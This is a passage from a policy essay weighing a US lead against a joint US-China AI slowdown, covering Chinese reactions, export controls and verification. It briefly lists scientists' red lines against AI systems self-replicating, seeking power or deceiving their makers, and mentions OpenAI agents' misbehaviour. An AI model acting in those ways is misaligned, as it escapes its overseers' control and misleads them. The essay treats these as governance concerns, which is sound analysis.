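In September, China's commerce ministry gave the clearest official Chinese reaction to a proposal for slowing down. It called Amodei's essay more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to the state-run Global Times. Stan observed that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

The newspaper also gathered comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He complained that Amodei asked Washington to hold China back and widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, objected to describing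 AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation. He argued that a company building such a technology is no longer an ordinary business but "strategic infrastructure".

As reported, these are mostly objections to the plan's export controls and to the person proposing it. They don't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally, without a tighter chip embargo. Ten days after the ministry's attack, Xi stood next to Trump and talked about keeping AI under control. Amodei's version, which combines a slowdown with denying China chips, may well be the one Beijing is least likely to consider fairly.

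A hostile press campaign also takes little effort. The commerce ministry's job includes fighting export controls, so it was unlikely to welcome an essay that called for more of them. The response shows that Beijing rejects this particular bargain, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would reject others.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would take advantage of it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed the usual view that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence. He argued that there was little evidence for it, and that Americans who insisted on it might bring about the race they feared.

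The "AI Plus" plan supports him, because its targets measure how many people use AI, not how capable the best model is. So does the gap between the two countries in data-centre spending, which is far larger than the gap in model quality. Bessent unintentionally added to the evidence in November, when he said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a couple of years, and thought that coming first would decide everything, would probably want every chip it could get.

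Beijing might, however, consider it more dangerous to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. A country that expects a long competition, including one that ends in superintelligence, has good reason to build its own chip industry.

Chinese companies also have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He said its main problem was a shortage of advanced chips rather than of money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. These goals matter even though they belong to companies, because private companies, rather than a government programme, also began the American pursuit of superintelligence.

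The Chinese state has also paid attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Beijing has had a state-backed institute with AGI in its name since 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who study Chinese scientific writing, argued in 2025 that China was pursuing AGI in ways that Americans tended to overlook, such as putting AI into robots and throughout the city of Wuhan.

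People in this dispute often mean different things by "racing". China is clearly competing to make useful AI and to catch up with American models, and some of its leading companies say they want to build superintelligence. There is much less public evidence that the government is running a crash programme to build it first and dominate its rivals. A secret programme might leave little public evidence. That possibility is a reason for verification and good intelligence, but it doesn't by itself show that such a programme exists.

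Ó hÉigeartaigh was also writing before AI progress accelerated in 2026. Chinese leaders have since seen AI systems help build newer ones and heard American executives warn about the consequences. They may have become more cautious or decided that they need to hurry, and Xi's public remarks are consistent with either.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is still right, the United States could slow down for a while at less risk than Trump supposes, and China would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence. But a government that thinks superintelligence is too far away to race for has no strong reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China could also change its mind, and it already has the companies that would do the work. A durable agreement would therefore have to work even if China later wanted to race.

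### What have scientists agreed unofficially?

Scientists from China and Western countries have gone much further than their governments. The best known of their unofficial dialogues, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computer science's Turing Award, endorsed a set of red lines. No AI system should:

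- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- consistently deceive its makers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. The first red line overlaps with the speed limit that Amodei proposed two and a half years later. It is stricter because it would forbid AI from improving itself without human approval, but looser because it would not limit the speed of improvement once people had approved.

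In Venice that September, the group called for agreements on how countries would respond to an AI emergency and for independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton taking part, it asked governments to set specific red lines that others could verify. Yao later signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, that came close to proposing the strongest form of joint restraint. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

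Other dialogues have had more modest aims. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre have brought together former officials and experts since 2019, mostly to discuss military AI. One result was a shared glossary, which helps because the two governments cannot agree on what to call the technology.

Some of the Chinese participants are well connected. Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Xue Lan, another participant in the safety dialogues, has chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Such people probably would not have signed a statement in Beijing if they had expected the leadership to object strongly. But a government can let its scientists explore an idea that it has no intention of adopting.

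The dialogues represent Washington even less. Bengio and Hinton both work in Canada, and the American participants are mainly academics with no role in the Trump administration. The dialogues' statements are good evidence that experts from both countries can agree on what to forbid, but neither government has imposed these red lines on its own companies.

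## Should a lead come before an agreement?

Many advocates of a lead would eventually accept an agreement with China, but they want the United States to get further ahead first. Anthropic argued in May that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei mainly wants a lead big enough to give American companies time to slow down and work on safety without China overtaking them. Aschenbrenner also wanted bargaining power. He thought that once China saw it had lost, Washington could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

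### How much time could a lead buy?

Amodei's argument begins with the claim that China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. He wrote in January that powerful AI would very likely arrive before China caught up, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If he is right, the United States needs to deny China chips for only a few years, but if powerful AI takes much longer, China may have plenty of its own by then.

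In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed 23 policies for a time when AI does most AI research, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* In a summary for a wider audience, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan put the US lead over China at about eight months and thought it could grow to more than two years. Stopping distillation might add seven months, by an industry estimate, and tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment "several" more. Stopping distillation would bring the lead to 15 months, so the controls would have to add at least nine to reach two years. Better security would not lengthen the lead, but without it China could steal the weights of the best American model and catch up overnight.

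If two countries normally advance at the same speed, the leader can delay its own work only by the length of its lead before the other catches up. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China. If American companies stopped, China would catch up in eight months. If they went at half speed, China would catch up in 16 months, but the Americans would have made eight months of progress in that time, so they would still have delayed their work by only eight months.

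The United States can also gain time by slowing China. If a chip shortage halved China's speed, China would need 16 months to close the same gap even if American companies stopped completely. This is why Amodei's December estimate of one or two extra years depends on both American restraint and limits on chips and distillation. EconoTimes described that estimate as his optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of gaining more time.

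The United States can't use the same months of its lead for both safety work and bargaining with China. If its companies spend the whole lead on safety, Washington will have none left when it makes China an offer.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could safely give up some of its lead because its real advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On those figures, the American company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use much of the rest for safety work.

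That argument is stronger than one based on a lead measured in months, because a country that pauses research for a year still has its data centres. But Parrack says it could fail if China pooled its companies' computing power when the United States could not, or if the export controls broke down. Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can copy or steal the results, and would use a slower pace partly to improve security.

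### Would American companies use the time?

A lead over China is national, but each American company decides how fast to develop AI, and its closest competitors are also American. Anthropic argued in May that a close race with Chinese developers would pressure companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions. The same reasoning applies to a close race between Anthropic and OpenAI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. A longer lead over China would not relieve this pressure on Anthropic, because its nearest rival would still be in California.

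The money at stake makes this harder. In September, Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market as it prepared to go public. It did so in November, so it now has public shareholders who may object if a competitor gets ahead.

There is some evidence that companies will hold back anyway. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei asked Congress to slow its competitors in the same way (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). That is a real sacrifice in such a competitive business, but the delay is short.

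His appeal to Congress suggests that he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In September Amodei had already warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A federal speed limit would solve both problems because it would bind every American company, so none would need to trust the others.

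It is uncertain whether Congress will pass a law. According to Amodei, the White House has encouraged companies to take steps similar to admitting outside evaluators, but Trump has opposed slowing down. Puel says Trump lost the recent elections over AI, which might make the next Congress more willing to pass a law. Without one, the company that slowed least would gain the most from everyone else's caution.

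Slowing down may set companies back less than they fear. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the company might lose little or no time overall. This is a good argument for modest caution but not for a two-year delay, because the setbacks so far have been much shorter.

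A year or two might also not be enough. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely if developers make the right choices, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, the United States would use up its buffer and still need an agreement with China.

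### An offer from strength

Under the bargain Aschenbrenner described in *Situational Awareness*, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expected Beijing to agree because it would know it could no longer win.

Beijing would also have to believe the promise. If a broken promise is worth nothing to China, it should accept when

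chance that Washington keeps its word × value of the offer > value of refusing

If Beijing refused the offer, it could continue its own research, steal the leading American model or sabotage the project. Suppose the offer is worth 6 to Beijing if Washington keeps its word and 0 if it doesn't, while refusing is worth 2. Beijing would then accept only if it believed the chance of Washington keeping its word was greater than one in three.

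A bigger American lead makes refusing a deal less attractive to China, because China has less hope of catching up. But it also gives Washington less reason to keep its word, because China would be less able to punish a broken promise. A lead big enough to make China want a deal could therefore also make that deal worthless to China.

The United States made a somewhat similar offer in 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected penalties that it could not veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any terms, so this doesn't prove that such offers always fail. But the Soviet Union would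 have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and Beijing could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that let the United States keep its lead until inspections were in place.

Washington could make its offer more believable by giving China something that is hard to take back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised a list of possible strategies that includes "Co-Development", in which an American-led consortium that included China would build safe superintelligence. The members would pool their computing power, govern the project jointly and monitor each other. Part-ownership would protect China much better than a promise would. It would also give away much of the advantage the United States had worked to get, so advocates of a lead would probably be reluctant to offer it.

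The offer would also have to come at the right moment. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Katzke and Futerman think a country in China's position might attack American data centres while it still could. Washington would have to make the offer after Beijing accepted that it was losing but before Beijing became desperate. Those two moments could be very close together, and American officials might not be able to tell them apart.

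### Would a later agreement be easier to verify?

An agreement made from a position of strength would still need verification. If China promised to train no model above a certain size, Washington would need to count China's chips, look for hidden sites and check what the chips were computing, as it would under an agreement made today.

A longer lead would give Washington more time to detect violations of an agreement. If American models were two years ahead, a secret Chinese project would have to make up two years of progress before it could give China an advantage, so inspectors would have months to find it.

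But the longer lead would make verification harder for China. An American company that cheated would start two years ahead and might gain a decisive advantage before Beijing could respond. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand more intrusive inspections of American data centres than Washington would need of Chinese ones. An agreement to inspect only China would avoid this problem, but it would no longer be joint restraint, and China would have little reason to sign it.

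Technology will make a later agreement easier to verify only if somebody develops that technology in the meantime. Fist and Khan say that no method of verifying AI is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on the problem. People who say an agreement can't be verified today but propose one for later therefore have a strong reason to fund this research now.

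### Do export controls help or hinder?

Export controls give Washington something to offer that China wants. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But controls are useful in a negotiation only if Washington might relax them, and Amodei wants to keep them in place while seeking cooperation on safety. Stan reported that in September he also asked Washington to refuse to sell China chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. Under that plan, China would mainly get American restraint in return for its own. That might be enough for a government that was very afraid of losing control of AI, but Beijing has shown no public sign of being that afraid.

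The events of 2026 don't clearly support either side of this debate. Washington tightened its chip rules shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. But China has not accepted any limits on AI development in response to the rules.

Selling chips has not produced limits so far. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few, so Washington can't get much in return for them. Chinese companies may still want better chips. According to Fist and Khan, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model as of August, on Nvidia's more advanced GB300s, which it used through a cloud service in Thailand.

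Critics worry that the controls push China to build its own chips faster. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and still depends heavily on foreign technology. It also cites the forecast that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027. The forecast suggests that the controls have not yet created a serious rival, but it doesn't show that Chinese production is shrinking, because the ratio would also halve if Huawei's output stayed the same and Nvidia's doubled.

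Researchers disagree about how much difference tighter rules would make. Fist and Khan estimate that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. China narrows the gap by:

- buying chips that Washington has approved for sale
- smuggling restricted chips
- getting foreign factories to make chips through front companies
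- renting American chips in other countries

Fist and Khan think tighter controls on chips and equipment could raise the American advantage in chip access to well over 100-fold. Anthropic cites a study that estimates an advantage of about 11-fold if Washington strengthens its restrictions. The two estimates may cover different years or count different chips, but they differ by a factor of almost ten, so it is hard to know how much time the controls could gain.

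For joint restraint, it matters who makes China's chips as well as how many it has. Inspectors could count Nvidia chips at factories in Taiwan without Beijing's permission, but they would need to enter Chinese factories to count Huawei's. This table gives the likely effects of different policies.

| US and allied policy | China's computing power | How easily inspectors could count its chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
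| Sell chips, deny equipment | Higher | Fairly easily, since foreign factories would make most of them |
| Deny chips, sell equipment | Lower at first, then growing | With difficulty, since Chinese factories would make most of them |
| Deny both | Lowest | With difficulty, but there would be fewer to count |

Fist and Khan favour denying China both AI chips and the equipment to make them. They think strict limits on equipment would leave American companies selling virtually all the world's AI chips, and the Commerce Department could then keep a register of where those chips go. This would help verification a great deal, provided that China could not build the equipment itself. Selling China chips for use in monitored data centres would make them even easier to count, but advocates of a lead would object.

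The controls on remote access involve a similar choice. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Thailand is fairly easy to watch, because the data centre's owner could report what it was doing and cut it off. EconoTimes reported that American export rules led the cloud company Bitdeer AI to restrict access in early December from countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. Closing this route should lengthen the American lead, but it will make an agreement harder to verify if Chinese companies move the work to Chinese chips at home.

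### The case for negotiating first

Some people would rather negotiate now, while only a few companies and chipmakers matter. A post on the AI Impacts blog names four people who warn about AI while apparently feeling unable to stop the race: Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind. It asks what would prevent them from agreeing to a pause and working out how to police it. China's leader would have to agree too, but the post asks whether anyone has shown that he can't be reasoned with.

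This makes the problem sound easier than it is. The executives answer to investors, and their companies might break competition law by making such a deal without the government. They also can't admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres or negotiate for Washington. But having so few companies to deal with is an advantage, and it probably won't last. Fist and Khan expect dangerous abilities to spread widely eventually, because training keeps getting more efficient. An agreement between two countries would then cover less and less of the problem.

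Terms that treat both countries equally may also be easier to accept now, while the gap is a matter of months and each government can imagine losing. If the United States were two years ahead, many Americans would ask why it should accept the same limits as China.

The main weakness of negotiating first is that the United States would give up some of its advantage. Leavy (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, although the plan would keep the chip controls. The objection applies more strongly to a common cap. If Chinese companies were eight months behind when American companies reached the cap, they could catch up in about eight months without breaking any rule.

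How much that would matter depends on whether the agreement held. If it did, China could catch up but could not legally exceed the cap. If it collapsed after a year, the two countries would resume the race with equally good models. The United States would have lost its eight-month lead but would still have nine or ten times as much computing power, if it had kept building data centres. It would be worse off if China had secretly trained a better model.

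A longer pause would be riskier for the United States. In ten years China could build a large chip industry, and the American advantage in computing power might disappear. An agreement meant to last that long would need to limit chips as well as training, or reassure Washington in some other way about what would happen when it ended.

### Doing some of both

Several proposals try to avoid choosing between a lead and an agreement.

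| Proposal | What the United States does first | What happens if China refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional pause | Offers to stop if China stops too | American companies carry on |
| Prepare while staying ahead | Funds verification and tightens chip controls | The United States keeps its lead and its new monitoring tools |
| National measures without a treaty | Slows its own companies and restricts China's access to chips and models | The slowdown continues until the lead runs out |

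According to EconoTimes, Amodei thought in December that a conditional pause could be worth considering but doubted that it would last. A conditional pause would protect the United States from stopping alone and test whether China was willing to stop. But Washington has not offered one. To make a real offer, it would have to name the limits, the inspections it would allow and a starting date. It would also need verification methods that worked. Otherwise a government that didn't want to pause could say it was willing and reject every method as inadequate.

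Fist, Khan and colleagues propose 23 policies, the most detailed plan to prepare for an agreement while staying ahead. Six concern verification, seven would extend the American lead and two concern diplomacy. The rest would make AI companies more open, strengthen the government's expertise and improve defences against cyberattacks and disease.

They propose a contest in which teams run small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Some estimates of how often inspectors would catch a violation could then be based on measurements instead of guesses. The hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. They also want the Pentagon's research agency to develop monitoring technology, as it did in Project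 Vela for the 1963 test ban.

The United States and China could begin some of this work together. Fist and Khan suggest that the two governments use their new dialogue to draft guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each would accept. They point out that companies from both countries signed the same safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

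The plan has two drawbacks for people who want joint restraint. First, it doesn't call for a slowdown now. If automated research crossed an agreed danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work and useful products, but the Institute for Progress says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Second, the plan would have American intelligence agencies spy on Chinese AI companies and officials while diplomats design inspections with Beijing. The superpowers did both during the Cold War, but Iraq's experience shows that a government may obstruct inspectors it thinks are spies.

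National measures, which Amodei prefers, would need the least from China, because Beijing would not have to agree to anything. The essay *America First* says that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow AI progress alone. It points out that people want coordination with China because they fear China would otherwise overtake the United States. An American slowdown could last for some time if Chinese progress depends mostly on American chips and models. Otherwise, the United States could safely slow down only for about as long as its lead over China.

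That time may be too short to finish the tools for a later agreement, which the Oxford team expected to take five years of serious effort. Even if the United States gained two years, as in Amodei's optimistic scenario, it would probably have to rely at first on cruder methods, such as on-site inspectors and slower connections between chips.
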